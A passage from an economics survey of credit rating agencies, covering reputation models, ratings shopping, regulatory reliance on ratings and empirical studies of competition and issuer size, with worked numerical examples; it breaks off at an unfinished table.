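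In the fee inequality, p multiplies the future income that the agency stands to lose. Neither can keep the agency honest if the other is zero, so Elamin is right that verification is necessary, but so is future income. When investors in the second model catch a lie, they stop using the agency, which is what Tillman meant by losing a reputation. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "reputation" means.

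Elamin describes a 2010 model in which a strong enough reputation for honesty made full disclosure possible without any verification. This result held for two kinds of project but not for three or more, and real agencies sort debts into many more than two grades.

The second model is limited because it assumes that verification happens automatically and costs nothing. In practice somebody has to pay for it, and investors who already trust the ratings have little reason to.

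### What investors learn from quiet years

Even investors who watch every default may learn very little. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that an agency is careful and a 20% chance that it is lax. If a careful agency would produce the observed record with probability a, and a lax one with probability b, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it is careful:

0.8a / (0.8a + 0.2b).

When a and b are equal, the answer is still 0.8. If careful and lax ratings perform alike until a downturn, twenty good years give investors no evidence about which kind they are relying on.

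Now suppose, using invented numbers, that a class of top-rated securities has a 5% chance of failing in a downturn if the agency was careful and a 15% chance if it was lax.

| What investors see | Probability that the agency is careful |
|---|---|
| Any number of good years | 0.80 |
| One downturn without a failure | 0.82 |
| One downturn with a failure | 0.57 |
| Failures in two separate downturns | 0.31 |

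After one failure, investors should still think it more likely than not that the agency was careful and unlucky.

Thousands of rated securities would quickly reveal a lax agency if their defaults were independent, but would do so much more slowly if they defaulted together. Suppose an agency rates 100 bonds AAA, and they deserve only BBB if the agency is lax. The ten-year default rates that Fitch derived from corporate bonds are 0.19% for AAA and 3.74% for BBB. With independent defaults, the chance of at least one default in ten years is 17% if the ratings are right and 98% if they are wrong, so a decade without a default would raise the agency's reputation from 0.80 to 0.99. But if all 100 bonds default together or not at all, even wrongly rated ones have a 96% chance of getting through the decade, and a clean record raises the agency's reputation only to 0.81. Senior tranches are closer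 to this second case because they fail mainly in a general slump.

A bad rating is hard to tell from bad luck, which weakens the agencies' claim that fear for their reputation keeps them accurate. The legal scholar Hunt points out in *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"* (2009) that a reputation for quality depends on customers eventually being able to judge quality. An agency can't consistently make that claim while also arguing that nobody can tell whether its ratings were poor.

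### Why accuracy falls in booms

An agency can also become less accurate without lying, by spending too little on analysis. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2010), in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, model an agency that chooses how much to pay its analysts. Higher pay attracts better analysts, who spot more of the bad investments. The agency earns a fee only when it gives a high rating, and investors leave permanently if an investment it rated highly defaults.

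An agency that spots a bad investment loses the fee but avoids the risk of a default that would end its business. Its gain is the probability of default multiplied by the present value of its future business, minus the fee. If that business is worth $1 million, the fee is $120,000 and a bad investment defaults 30% of the time, the gain is $180,000. If a boom cuts the default probability to 15%, the gain falls to $30,000. If the boom also raises the fee to $150,000, the gain falls to zero, and the agency has no reason to pay for better analysts.

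In the model, booms also raise the share of good investments, which leaves fewer bad ones to find, and make skilled analysts more expensive because other employers want them. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro cite press reports that investment banks offered million-dollar packages to rating analysts at the height of the mortgage boom. They also quote an S&P employee who complained in October 2006 of "our severe understaffing situation".

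The clearest results assume that one period's conditions don't predict the next period's, so a boom changes the agency's current incentives but not the value of its future income. If booms tend to last, the fall in accuracy may disappear. A permanent fall in default rates gives the agency more future income to protect, because its business is likely to survive longer. But Bar-Isaac and Shapiro prove that the lower risk of being exposed outweighs this, so ratings still become less accurate.

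The model assumes that good investments never default, which favors the reputation argument. A default on a highly rated investment therefore always proves that the rating was wrong, and investors respond with the harshest punishment available. If investors allowed for bad luck, the agency would have less reason to spend on accuracy.

### Agreeing with what everyone already believes

Both lying and underspending depend on the agency's wish for profit. Mariano (2012), in *Market Power and Reputational Concerns in the Ratings Industry*, removes the conflict of interest and still finds inaccurate ratings. The agency in this model wants only to look competent. It knows whether its private information is precise or noisy, but the public doesn't. If the public strongly expects a project to be good and an agency with noisy information finds otherwise, the agency may still give a good rating, because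 contradicting the public and being wrong would reveal that its information is noisy.

Mariano suggests this helps explain the ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs before the crisis. Few people fully understood these securities, but many investors considered them conservative, and an agency that rated them highly looked as if it understood them.

Conforming isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose the agency's analysis is right 80% of the time and the public correctly believes that 95% of projects are good. Even after an unfavourable analysis, a project has an 83% chance of being good. *Do Reputational Concerns Lead to Reliable Ratings?* (Mariano, 2008), an earlier version of the paper, shows that an agency with noisy information, trying only to minimise mistakes, would ignore its unfavourable findings in such a case. But the public may be wrong. If its confidence comes from years of few defaults,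 or from earlier ratings, an agency that conforms repeats the public's error and appears to confirm it.

The earlier version also contains an opposite result. When the public expects a project to be good but is not very sure, a monopolist agency with noisy information sometimes gives a bad rating even though its own analysis is favourable. Investors then don't fund the project, so nobody can find out whether the rating was wrong. This result depends on the agency receiving its fee in advance, whatever the rating. An agency that earned its fee only from favourable ratings would lose income by being this cautious. Competition also changes the result, because an agency that fears replacement has more reason to take a risk and show that its information is precise.

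### New products and the reputation an agency doesn't yet have

Hunt argues that the reputation defence fails for new products even if investors eventually judge every rating correctly. An agency that has never rated a type of security has no reputation for rating it, and so has none to lose.

In Hunt's example, investors buy the ratings, so the agency has no issuer to please. A good-quality rating on the new product is worth $1,000 to an investor, and a poor-quality one costs the investor $500 by steering them towards worse investments. If investors think there is a 75% chance that the agency can rate the product well, a rating is worth 0.75 × $1,000 − 0.25 × $500, or $625, to them. An agency that knows it can't rate the product well earns more by selling ratings until investors find out than by declining, which earns it nothing. Investors are still right to buy, because they gain on average.

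This argument rests on three assumptions. The first is that failure with the new product doesn't damage the agency's older business, because investors judge the older business on its own record. Consistent with this, Moody's structured-finance revenue in the second quarter of 2008 was 56% lower than a year earlier, while its revenue from rating US investment-grade debt grew. Hunt adds that some damage to the older business would not change the conclusion if the new product were lucrative enough.

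The second assumption, that the agency knows its ratings are poor, has weaker evidence behind it. Hunt cites internal messages that SEC staff found, including one from an analyst who wrote that the firm's model did not capture "half" of a deal's risk. Such messages show that some employees had doubts about particular deals, but not that managers thought the agency incapable of rating the whole class of deals. If managers trusted their models, neither concern for reputation nor a penalty for knowingly poor ratings would have stopped them from issuing the ratings.

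The third assumption is that the agency can't earn more by waiting until it has learned to rate the product well. Hunt thinks waiting would rarely pay, since the market may never develop without the agency's rating, and the agency may be able to learn only by taking part in that market.

How well the argument fits the crisis depends on which securities count as new. Issuers had sold tranched mortgage securities since the 1980s, and Tillman defended S&P by citing its record on them, so S&P had a reputation in that market. Securities backed by subprime loans became important only in the 2000s, and CDOs built from them had an even shorter history. The argument is also weaker if an agency expects to rate a series of new products and investors judge its ability to rate each one by how it handled the last.

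## Ratings shopping, complex products and trusting investors

Even if every agency is competent and honest, published ratings can be too high on average when issuers choose which ratings investors see. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) show how this happens in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*. In their model, an issuer can ask one or two agencies for a private estimate of what a security is worth. Each agency truthfully reports its estimate, which is the real value plus a random error that is as likely to be negative as positive. After seeing one estimate, the issuer decides whether to ask for another, then chooses which to publish. Skreta and Veldkamp define a more complex security as one with larger errors, so two honest agencies disagree more about its value.

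### How far the best estimate overshoots

Suppose that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the issuer asks two agencies and publishes only the higher estimate. The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average of the two estimates is correct on average, so the bias is half the expected gap. That gap is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ, which makes the published estimate too high by σ/√π, or 0.56σ. The best of three estimates is too high by 3σ/(2√π), or 0.85σ. (Skreta and Veldkamp's working paper prints σ/π for the two-agency case. The slip understates the bias in a numerical illustration but doesn't affect the argument.)

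In rating notches, where one notch is a step such as from A to A+, the average overstatement is as follows.

| Standard deviation of an agency's error | One agency | Best of two | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 notches | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 notch | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 notches | 0 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The bias is too small to notice for a simple bond. But if agencies typically misjudge a security by two notches, an issuer choosing among three agencies can turn an A into something close to AA− without anyone lying. A fourth agency would raise the bias to about 1.03σ. Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that more competition cannot stop ratings shopping and may make it worse, because each new agency gives issuers another chance of an error in their favor.

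The calculation depends on the agencies' errors being independent. If the errors have a correlation of r, the bias shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r), so at a correlation of 0.75 the best of two ratings is only 0.28σ too high. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, Skreta and Veldkamp note that honest mistakes alone could explain inflated ratings only if many agencies made the same one, such as assuming too little correlation between defaults. But the more the agencies shared an error, the less an issuer could gain by choosing among their ratings. Shopping and a shared mistake could both have contributed to inflated ratings in the mortgage crisis, but the more one contributed, the less the other could have.

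### Why issuers shop for complex securities

Investors in the model dislike risk, so they pay more when a second published rating makes them surer of what they are buying. An issuer deciding whether to hide the lower estimate weighs this benefit against the lower value that the estimate would suggest.

When a security is simple, the agencies' estimates are nearly identical and the issuer has no reason to hide one. As complexity increases, the estimates differ more and hiding the worse one becomes more profitable. When a security is extremely complex, investors give ratings so little weight that issuers stop buying them, and the bias disappears. In Skreta and Veldkamp's numerical example, this happens once a rating's typical error is nearly three times investors' own uncertainty about the security.

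Complexity helps explain why ratings shopping became a problem when it did. Issuers had been paying for ratings, and choosing among them, since the 1970s, but for most of that time upgrades were more common than downgrades. Skreta and Veldkamp suggest that the incentive to shop stayed latent until hard-to-rate products dominated the market. Sales of CDOs backed by structured securities rose from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006. Issuers could also make the problem worse, since those that plan to shop may profit from designing securities on which agencies will disagree.

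Complex CDOs defaulted far more often than corporate bonds with the same ratings, which is consistent with this account. But they would also have done so if the agencies had made the same mistake or deliberately inflated their ratings, and Skreta and Veldkamp concede that even bad luck could have produced this pattern.

### Why investors might not correct for the bias

An investor who knew σ, and knew that the issuer had picked the better of two estimates, could correct the rating by subtracting 0.56σ. Skreta and Veldkamp assume instead that investors treat each published rating as unbiased. They justify this by arguing that investors had learned about ratings mostly from simple bonds, whose published ratings were close to unbiased. If securities became more complex without investors noticing, even rational investors would keep trusting ratings until they had seen a long run of results from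 the new securities. That could take many years because senior tranches so rarely default.

It is less clear that investors missed the increase in complexity. Skreta and Veldkamp themselves quote Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, who said in May 2005 that CDO tranches posed challenges to even the most sophisticated investors and warned them not to rely solely on the agencies. Investors could still know that a product was complicated without knowing how many ratings its issuer had collected and discarded. The assumption that they did not fully understand this practice is important, because investors who did would treat any missing rating as bad news, and issuers would then have to publish every rating.

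### Adding agencies that can lie

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, combine shopping with an agency that is willing to inflate. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. Good ones never default, and bad ones default with probability p. The agency receives a private signal of the investment's quality that is correct with probability e. It names a fee and shows its rating to the issuer, which pays only if it wants the rating published.

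A share α of investors is trusting and takes any rating at face value. The others are sophisticated and work out what the agency had an incentive to report. All of them will buy one unit without a rating, but they will buy a second only if they believe the investment is good.

Now suppose that the agency's signal is unfavourable. If it gives a good rating anyway, the investment is in fact bad with probability e and then defaults with probability p. Bolton and colleagues assume that after a default investors can tell a lie from an honest error, and that they punish only the lie. A lie costs the agency its future profits, worth ρ. The agency therefore inflates whenever

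fee > e × p × ρ.

The fee depends on what a good rating is worth to the issuer. Sophisticated investors ignore an agency that calls everything good, so the issuer sells two units to each trusting investor, at a profit of V_G per unit, and nothing to anyone else. Without a rating it could have sold one unit to everybody, at a profit of V_0. The most it will pay is the difference, and a single agency inflates if

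2αV_G − V_0 > e × p × ρ,

where the left side is the fee per investor in the market, and ρ is measured in the same way.

In a hypothetical example, there are 1,000 investors, V_G is $80 and V_0 is $110. The agency's signal is right 95% of the time, bad investments default 20% of the time, and the agency's total future profits are worth $120,000. The expected cost of lying is therefore 0.95 × 0.2 × $120,000 = $22,800. If 80% of investors are trusting, the issuer will pay at most $18,000 for an inflated rating, so the agency stays honest. If 90% are trusting, the issuer will pay up to $34,000, so the agency lies.

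Sophisticated investors don't buy when a rating is inflated. Under the model's assumptions about prices, a single agency can therefore profit from inflating ratings only if more than half of all investors are trusting. This condition is hard to meet in a market made up largely of banks, insurers and professional fund managers, unless many of them had some other reason to accept a rating without question.

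### Why two agencies can do worse than one

With two agencies, each can charge only for what its good rating adds to the other's. If V_GG is the profit per unit when investors see two good ratings, both agencies inflate when

2α(V_GG − V_G) > e × p × ρ_D,

where ρ_D is what each of them stands to lose. A second favourable opinion adds less than the first, so the fee for lying is lower than a monopolist's. But an agency that shares the market probably has less future business to protect, and the two effects pull in opposite directions.

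Ratings shopping can make a second agency harmful even when both agencies are honest. Suppose each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent.

| Rule for accepting an investment | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Share of accepted investments that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only agency rates it good | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| At least one of two agencies rates it good | 96% | 36% | 73% |
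| Both agencies rate it good | 64% | 4% | 94% |

Two honest ratings contain more information than one, as the last row shows, but investors lose much of that information if the issuer can hide an unfavourable rating. The agencies disagree about 32% of investments, and those investments are equally likely to be good or bad. A trusting investor who sees only the favourable rating believes the investment has an 80% chance of being good.

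Trusting investors then buy too much, at prices that drive sophisticated investors away. Bolton and colleagues prove that, when enough investors are trusting, one honest agency produces a larger total gain than two honest agencies if issuers can hide ratings. If ratings would be inflated with either one agency or two, adding the second does not change the total gain. Competition increases the gain when a single agency would inflate ratings but two would be honest, which happens only if relatively few investors are trusting. In the model, the best arrangement is to keep both agencies and require the issuer to buy and publish both ratings.

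The result is a strong argument against expecting entry alone to fix ratings, but a weaker argument for monopoly. Bolton and colleagues treat reputation as a fixed sum in most of their analysis. They let it depend on future fees only in a two-period model, where every agency inflates its ratings in the last period because it has no future fees left to lose.

### What happens in a boom

Bolton and colleagues expect more ratings inflation in booms for two reasons. Fewer investors check ratings for themselves, which raises α, and inflated ratings are less likely to be exposed because fewer bad investments default, as in Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model. In the example above, raising α by ten percentage points nearly doubled the fee an issuer would pay.

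The argument from lower default rates is weaker. When even bad investments become safer, an investor gains less from knowing which ones are bad, so issuers will pay less for a good rating. In the condition for two agencies, the fee and the expected penalty both fall in proportion to p, so p cancels out if everything else stays the same.

Default risk matters again in the two-period version, where a lie puts next period's fee at risk instead of a fixed sum. The fee cancels out, as it did in the simplest version of Lo's model, and the agency inflates unless it values the future at least 1/(ep) times as much as the present. The second period stands for all the agency's later business, so it can count for more than the first. With a signal that is right 95% of the time, the threshold is 5.3 when bad investments default 20% of the time and 10.5 when they default 10% of the time. This version also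 implies that agencies are most tempted to inflate ratings near the end of a boom, when managers expect less business to follow.

### Rational investors and hidden contacts

Ratings shopping does not require trusting investors. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) assumes that agencies are honest and investors are fully rational, and finds that the outcome depends on whether investors can see which agencies an issuer has approached.

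Ratings shopping stops if investors can tell that an issuer has obtained a rating, even if they can't see the rating itself. If the issuer doesn't publish it, investors assume it is the worst possible rating. An issuer with a rating only slightly better than the worst would therefore gain by publishing it, and the same reasoning leads issuers with every higher rating to publish too.

In practice, investors usually did not know whether an issuer had shopped for ratings. Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's ratings business, who acknowledged that there was a lot of shopping and added, "What the market doesn't know is who's seen certain transactions". An investor who sees a single good rating can't tell whether the issuer stopped there or went to another agency and hid a bad result. Assuming a hidden bad result would undervalue the securities of issuers that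 stopped, so the price ends up between what investors would pay if they knew the issuer had stopped and what they would pay if they knew it had hidden a bad result.

One of Sangiorgi and Spatt's examples illustrates the size of this effect. Each project costs $1. The 40% of projects that are good return $2, and the rest return nothing. Each agency is right 90% of the time.

- A project with one good rating, and no second opinion, has an 86% chance of success and is worth $1.71.
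- A project with two good ratings is worth $1.96, which gives an issuer that already has one a reason to seek another.
- If the second rating is bad, the chance of success falls back to 40%. The project is worth only $0.80, less than it costs, but the issuer can hide the rating and sell it anyway.

In this illustration, issuers with a good first rating seek a second one 68% of the time, so about 31% of projects with a single published rating also have a bad one that the issuer hid. Rational investors allow for this and pay $1.43. That price is right on average, but investors overpay by $0.63 for each project with a hidden bad rating and underpay by $0.29 for each of the others. A project with one good rating fails 29% of the time, twice as often as it would if issuers hid nothing.

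Investors who discount ratings protect themselves from losing money on average, but they don't make ratings accurate or keep bad projects from getting funded. Sangiorgi and Spatt also find that issuers buy more ratings than are worth producing, because each one comes with the option to hide it. A deal with two or three published ratings may therefore still have been shopped. Issuers as a group would be better off if they could commit not to shop, but agencies can charge more for a rating that an issuer can keep secret, and in the model they choose secrecy when the choice is theirs.

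Sangiorgi and Spatt would require issuers to disclose the preliminary ratings they receive. The SEC proposed such a rule in 2009 but did not adopt it. Skreta and Veldkamp are more doubtful that disclosure rules can work, because informal advice is hard to distinguish from a rating. An issuer that dislikes a preliminary rating can also alter the security slightly, so that the old rating no longer applies to anything on sale.

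### Investors who profit from the label

Bolton and colleagues give several reasons why an investor might be trusting. For example, pension fund managers may have little of their own pay at stake, or regulation may limit them to highly rated securities. The trusting group therefore includes both buyers who believe the rating and buyers who may know it is inflated but want the security anyway.

Suppose an insurer saves $3 a year in capital costs on every $1,000 of AAA debt it holds. A seller offers it a security that is rated AAA but deserves only an AA, and the insurer puts the cost of the extra risk at $2 a year. If the security pays the normal AAA rate, the insurer is still $1 a year better off buying it, so proof that the rating was wrong would not change its decision.

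*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models a market in which ratings both inform investors and determine how regulators treat them. Rules that favour highly rated securities always increase the volume of such securities. When the regulatory advantage is modest, these rules can make ratings either more or less informative. Once the advantage is large enough, the agency profits more from inflating ratings to help investors get around the rules than from finding out which securities are good, and its ratings stop informing investors. The model gives a formal basis to Partnoy's idea of a regulatory licence. Because its investors are rational, it also shows that ratings can become uninformative without anyone being fooled.

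Replacing ratings with a direct test of quality would not necessarily stop rating inflation. Josephson and Shapiro (2015), in *Credit Ratings and Structured Finance*, model rational investors who are allowed to buy a security only if they expect it to be worth at least some minimum, whatever its letter grade. The agency helps design the securities it rates, and it may be either truthful or opportunistic. A higher minimum leads an opportunistic agency to inflate its ratings more.

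This happens because good assets are scarce. Suppose good assets are worth $100 to investors and bad ones $40. If the minimum average value is $80, an arranger with 100 good assets can add 50 bad ones and sell 150 securities. If regulators raise the minimum to $90, the arranger can add only 20 bad assets and sell 120 securities. With fewer securities to rate, the agency expects less income from future deals, so it has less reason to protect its reputation today.

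The example shows that a stricter rule can backfire, but not that the effect would be large. Each security also sells for more under the stricter rule. If bad assets are worth $30 to the issuer, an opportunistic agency that investors fully trust could fill the whole pool with them and make $7,500 at the lower minimum and $7,200 at the higher one, only 4% less.

Josephson and Shapiro also give tranching a purpose it lacks in Bolton and colleagues' account. In that account, an issuer that can restructure a badly rated investment makes the senior part just safe enough to earn a good rating, and the only effect is that trusting investors buy too much. But this part of their analysis assumes that every investor is trusting. If some investors can hold only high-quality securities, dividing a pool to suit them can create real gains, though it also gives an opportunistic agency something to exploit.

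### Different remedies for the two kinds of investor

Investors who believe inflated ratings would benefit from seeing every rating an issuer obtained, or a published record of how each agency's past ratings turned out. In their CEPR column, Skreta and Veldkamp suggest that the crisis may have made investors somewhat less trusting, although a new kind of product could bring the problem back. Changing who pays could also help, because investors who buy their own ratings have no reason to hide the bad ones. The first buyer, though, may have to cover most of the cost of the analysis. If rating a security costs $1 million, 100 investors could pay $10,000 each, but perhaps none will want to buy unless the others do.

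Bolton and colleagues favour making issuers pay before they learn the rating and requiring the rating to be published. Both measures are needed because paying in advance removes the agency's reward for a good grade, while publication stops the issuer from hiding a bad one. An agency that gets the same fee whatever it finds also has less reason to spend money on analysis, so they would have regulators oversee its methods.

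None of this removes the insurer's $3 saving. When investors profit from the label, regulators have to reduce its value or stop agencies from awarding it too easily. Economists disagree about which is better. Opp and colleagues' result suggests that a large regulatory advantage is dangerous in itself, whereas Efing (2013) finds that welfare gains are largest when regulators keep ratings-based capital rules and also discipline the agencies.

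Prices can distinguish the two kinds of investor. Those who take ratings at face value should accept the same interest rate on every AAA security of a given type and maturity. Those who want a AAA rating but understand the risk should demand more interest on the AAA securities they consider weaker, even if the rules lead them to accept less than they otherwise would.

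## Large clients, rival agencies and a reputation for leniency

An agency's income depends on what both investors and issuers think of it. Issuers choose which agency to hire, and an issuer with a weak deal wants one that will rate it leniently. An agency would earn the most if investors thought it strict and issuers thought it lenient. Frenkel (2015) calls this a "double reputation" in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, and argues that agencies may inflate ratings to build one in markets with few issuers, such as those for mortgage securities and CDOs.

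### What regular clients learn

Issuers and investors can hold different opinions of an agency because they know different things. As Jeon and Lovo explain the model, an issuer knows the quality of its own deal. If a bad deal gets a good rating, the issuer learns at once that the agency may be lenient, while investors see only another good rating.

Suppose everyone starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that an agency is lenient. A lenient agency gives good ratings to 80% of bad deals, and a strict one gives them to 10% by mistake. Both types give good ratings to all good deals, and half of all deals are good. An issuer then brings the agency two bad deals in a row, and both get good ratings.

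| Estimated chance that the agency is lenient | Issuer | Investors |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% |
| After the first rating | 67% | 29% |
| After the second rating | 94% | 40% |

Defaults would eventually close much of this gap, but they may take years, and in the meantime the issuer can bring more deals.

A rating agency has reason to care about an issuer's opinion of it only if the issuer comes back. A company that sells a bond every few years brings too little business to matter, but the largest issuers of mortgage securities brought much more. *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2010) finds that the five largest issuers accounted for 38% to 47% of deals in every year from 2000 to 2006, or about 8% to 9% each on average.

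Frenkel offers this as an explanation for ratings inflation in structured finance in particular. But structured securities were also more complex than corporate bonds, harder to check and faster-growing, and each of those differences could also explain the inflation. A better test is whether, within the mortgage market, agencies treated large regular issuers more generously than small ones. This test is imperfect because small issuers could have heard about an agency's leniency from the bankers who arranged their deals.

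### When accuracy drives customers away

In Bouvard and Levy's model (*Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, 2013), a certifier can want a reputation for leniency even though each seller appears only once and everyone shares the same opinion of the certifier. It collects the same fee in advance whatever it finds, so it earns nothing extra today by passing a bad product. It wants a lenient reputation to attract as many sellers as possible.

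Sellers with good products like an accurate certifier, because buyers pay more for products it approves. Sellers with bad products also like the higher price, but they need a reasonable chance of being approved. If the certifier rejects too many of them, they stop paying to apply.

The table gives an example of their model. In this example, 40% of sellers have good products, and applying costs 10% of what a good product is worth to buyers. The lowest price an owner of a good product would accept is equally likely to be any figure from zero to that full value. A bad product is worthless, and the certifier never rejects a good one.

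| Bad products caught | Price of an approved product, as a share of a good one's value | Good sellers who apply | Bad sellers who apply | All sellers who apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 30% | 100% | 72% |
| 80% | 64% | 54% | 100% | 82% |
| 87% | 78% | 68% | 100% | 87% |
| 88% | 83% | 73% | 81% | 78% |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 0% | 36% |

Greater accuracy brings in more business up to a point. Beyond that point it drives off bad sellers faster than it attracts good ones, and at 90% accuracy the certifier has lost more than half its customers. A certifier with too strong a reputation for accuracy therefore has a reason to become less careful, so that future sellers of bad products will find it worth applying. The drop is steep partly because all bad sellers here are identical, and in a real market they would leave more gradually.

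Mathis and colleagues describe a different problem, in which an agency cares about its reputation but sometimes finds a fee more tempting. In Bouvard and Levy's model, concern for reputation itself makes the certifier less accurate, so charging in advance doesn't remove the incentive. Bouvard and Levy quote Mark Froeba, a former senior vice-president of Moody's, who described a deliberate effort there to replace a culture of getting ratings right with one that was "supposed to be 'business-friendly'".

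The two models predict different things when a few issuers return often. In Frenkel's, each inflated rating impresses a client with a lot of future business, so an agency gains more from leniency as the market becomes more concentrated. In Bouvard and Levy's, the gain depends on how many potential customers have something to hide, not on market concentration, and a lenient agency is lenient to large and small issuers alike. Evidence that large clients got better ratings would therefore support Frenkel's model, but a lack of such evidence would not count against Bouvard and Levy's.

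### How a rival changes the value of a good reputation

Bouvard and Levy find that the effect of competition on ratings depends on whether sellers can use more than one certifier, although regulators and legislators have often assumed that more competition would improve ratings. If each seller must choose one, good sellers go to the more reputable firm. The rest follow, because a firm's approval is worth little if good sellers don't use it. This pushes both firms to be accurate. If sellers can use both, and a second approval is cheap enough, they all apply to both. The firms then share the same customers, and each has a reason to be less strict when its rival is strict, so that together they don't deter bad sellers. Mortgage securities were closer to the second case, since about 80% of tranches carried two or three ratings.

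Lo also reaches a pessimistic answer, but for a different reason. In this model, each issuer hires at most one agency and investors are fully rational, so ratings shopping plays no role. Even without rivals, an agency usually only just breaks even when it lies, so bad deals yield no profit for a rival to compete away.

Agencies make their profit on good deals, and competition reduces that profit. A good reputation then brings in less future income, while the gain from a lie is unchanged, so agencies lie more often.

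In the earlier fee example, the agency with $50,000 of other income per period refused to lie for a $120,000 fee because its future income was worth $165,000. Suppose a rival's arrival cuts the agency's expected income from honest ratings of complex deals from $60,000 to $20,000 per period. Its future income is then worth $105,000, so it would accept the $120,000. The change doesn't cancel out, as it did when all fees rose or fell together, because only the income from honest ratings has fallen.

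Lo's result depends on the assumption that competition does not change what an agency gains from lying. But in Bolton and colleagues' model, a rival also reduces what an agency can charge for a false rating.

In 2002, the economist Johannes Hörner showed that competition can strengthen reputation, because firms may take more care over quality when dissatisfied customers can easily go elsewhere. This works well for restaurants, for example, where the customer who pays also suffers from a bad meal. When issuers pay for ratings, the issuer is the customer who can most easily leave, and it may do so because a rating was accurate.

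### Fitch's growth in corporate ratings

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses the rise of Fitch to test the effect of competition. Fitch was a minor firm until new managers recapitalised it in 1989. It merged with the London-based agency IBCA in 1997 and bought two more competitors in 2000. Its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

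Fitch grew much faster in some industries than others. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share of ratings rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, water, truck and pipeline transport. Becker and Milbourn ask whether ratings from Moody's and S&P got worse where Fitch gained most, after allowing for each company's characteristics, lasting differences between industries and year-to-year changes that affected every industry.

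They find that ratings from Moody's and S&P moved up towards AAA and became less closely related to the yields investors demanded, and that S&P's ratings became worse at predicting default. In one version of the default test, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

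Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every public corporate bond in the US whether or not the issuer pays. An issuer could add a Fitch rating but couldn't avoid the other two. Bonds with a Fitch rating had slightly lower ratings from Moody's and S&P than similar bonds without one, which is the opposite of the pattern across industries.

Accounting ratios predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as elsewhere, so defaults had not become harder to foresee there. This counts against the explanation that Fitch grew fastest where companies were hard to assess. Becker and Milbourn also repeat the analysis using only the growth that Fitch's 1995 market share would have predicted, which later events could not have influenced. This approach would still mislead if the industries where Fitch started small were heading for higher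 ratings anyway.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the link between Fitch's share and the level of corporate ratings and found no relation once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. This study and the 2011 one disagree about how to separate Fitch's effect from whatever else distinguished the industries it entered. The case that competition harmed corporate ratings is weaker than the 2011 results alone suggest.

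We can learn little about mortgage securities from either study. Becker and Milbourn point out that Fitch had a substantial presence in structured finance early on, so they had no comparable entry to study.

### S&P's move into insurance ratings

A.M. Best was the only agency rating insurers until S&P entered the market. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips found that S&P applied stricter standards than A.M. Best. Becker and Milbourn acknowledge that this result contrasts with their own, since insurance ratings became more informative with two agencies instead of one. They add that the finding relies on a particular model of what rating each insurer should have had.

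A new agency might win business by being strict if the existing agency puts strong and middling insurers in the same category, because the strong ones would pay for a tougher opinion that sets them apart. Fitch had less opportunity to do this in corporate bonds, where issuers already had ratings from two established agencies.

The number of agencies may matter too. Becker and Milbourn suggest that reputation works best with modest competition, which would be consistent with a second agency helping and a third doing harm. This explanation is still a guess, since there is only one example of each.

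### Did large mortgage issuers get better ratings?

He, Qian and Strahan (2011), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, compare large and small issuers of mortgage securities sold between 2000 and 2006 without the backing of government-sponsored agencies such as Fannie Mae. They measure an issuer's size by its share of all deals in the previous year. For simple comparisons, they call an issuer large if its market share is in the top 10% that year. The top five in 2006, all of which failed in the crisis, were Countrywide, General Motors (through its finance arm), Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and IndyMac.

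The first comparison is of the share of each deal that the agencies rated AAA, across 5,548 deals. In 2000 the median share was just above 96% for both large and small issuers. Both medians fell as the market moved into riskier loans, but the median for small issuers fell further, and by 2006 the gap had reached about ten percentage points.

This looks like favouritism, but it could also mean that large issuers had better loans. The loans whose characteristics He and colleagues could observe suggest the reverse. Large issuers' deals had more loans from Arizona, California, Florida and Nevada, where house prices rose and later fell the most, and were less spread out geographically. An issuer that expects generous ratings also has a reason to put its worst loans into its deals. If it does, comparing AAA shares will understate the favouritism, because worse loans should mean a smaller AAA share.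 He and colleagues therefore treat this first test as only suggestive.

The paper gets around the problem by comparing securities with the same rating. A rating is supposed to account for loan quality. If a large issuer has worse loans, the agency should require more subordination, and the AAA tranche should be as safe as any other issuer's. Investors would then have no reason to demand a higher yield because of who issued it.

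During the boom of 2004–2006, investors demanded higher yields on large issuers' tranches than on similarly rated tranches from small issuers. A study by He and colleagues finds that the yield spread, the extra interest over a benchmark rate, was about 10% higher for large issuers, or about 15 basis points on an average spread of 147. It finds no significant difference outside the boom years.

By April 2009, the median price of tranches issued in 2004–2006 had fallen by 54% for large issuers and 37% for small ones. Among AAA tranches, prices fell by 15 percentage points more for large issuers than for small ones. These comparisons draw only on the 9,299 tranches with available price histories, most of them from the larger deals.

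The next table compares an issuer that has a 10% market share in a boom year with a very small one, after He and colleagues control for differences between deals. The last column adds "issuer fixed effects", which remove lasting differences between issuers, so the estimate depends on changes in each issuer's own market share and in market conditions.

| Outcome for the large issuer | Without issuer fixed effects | With issuer fixed effects |
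|---|---|---|
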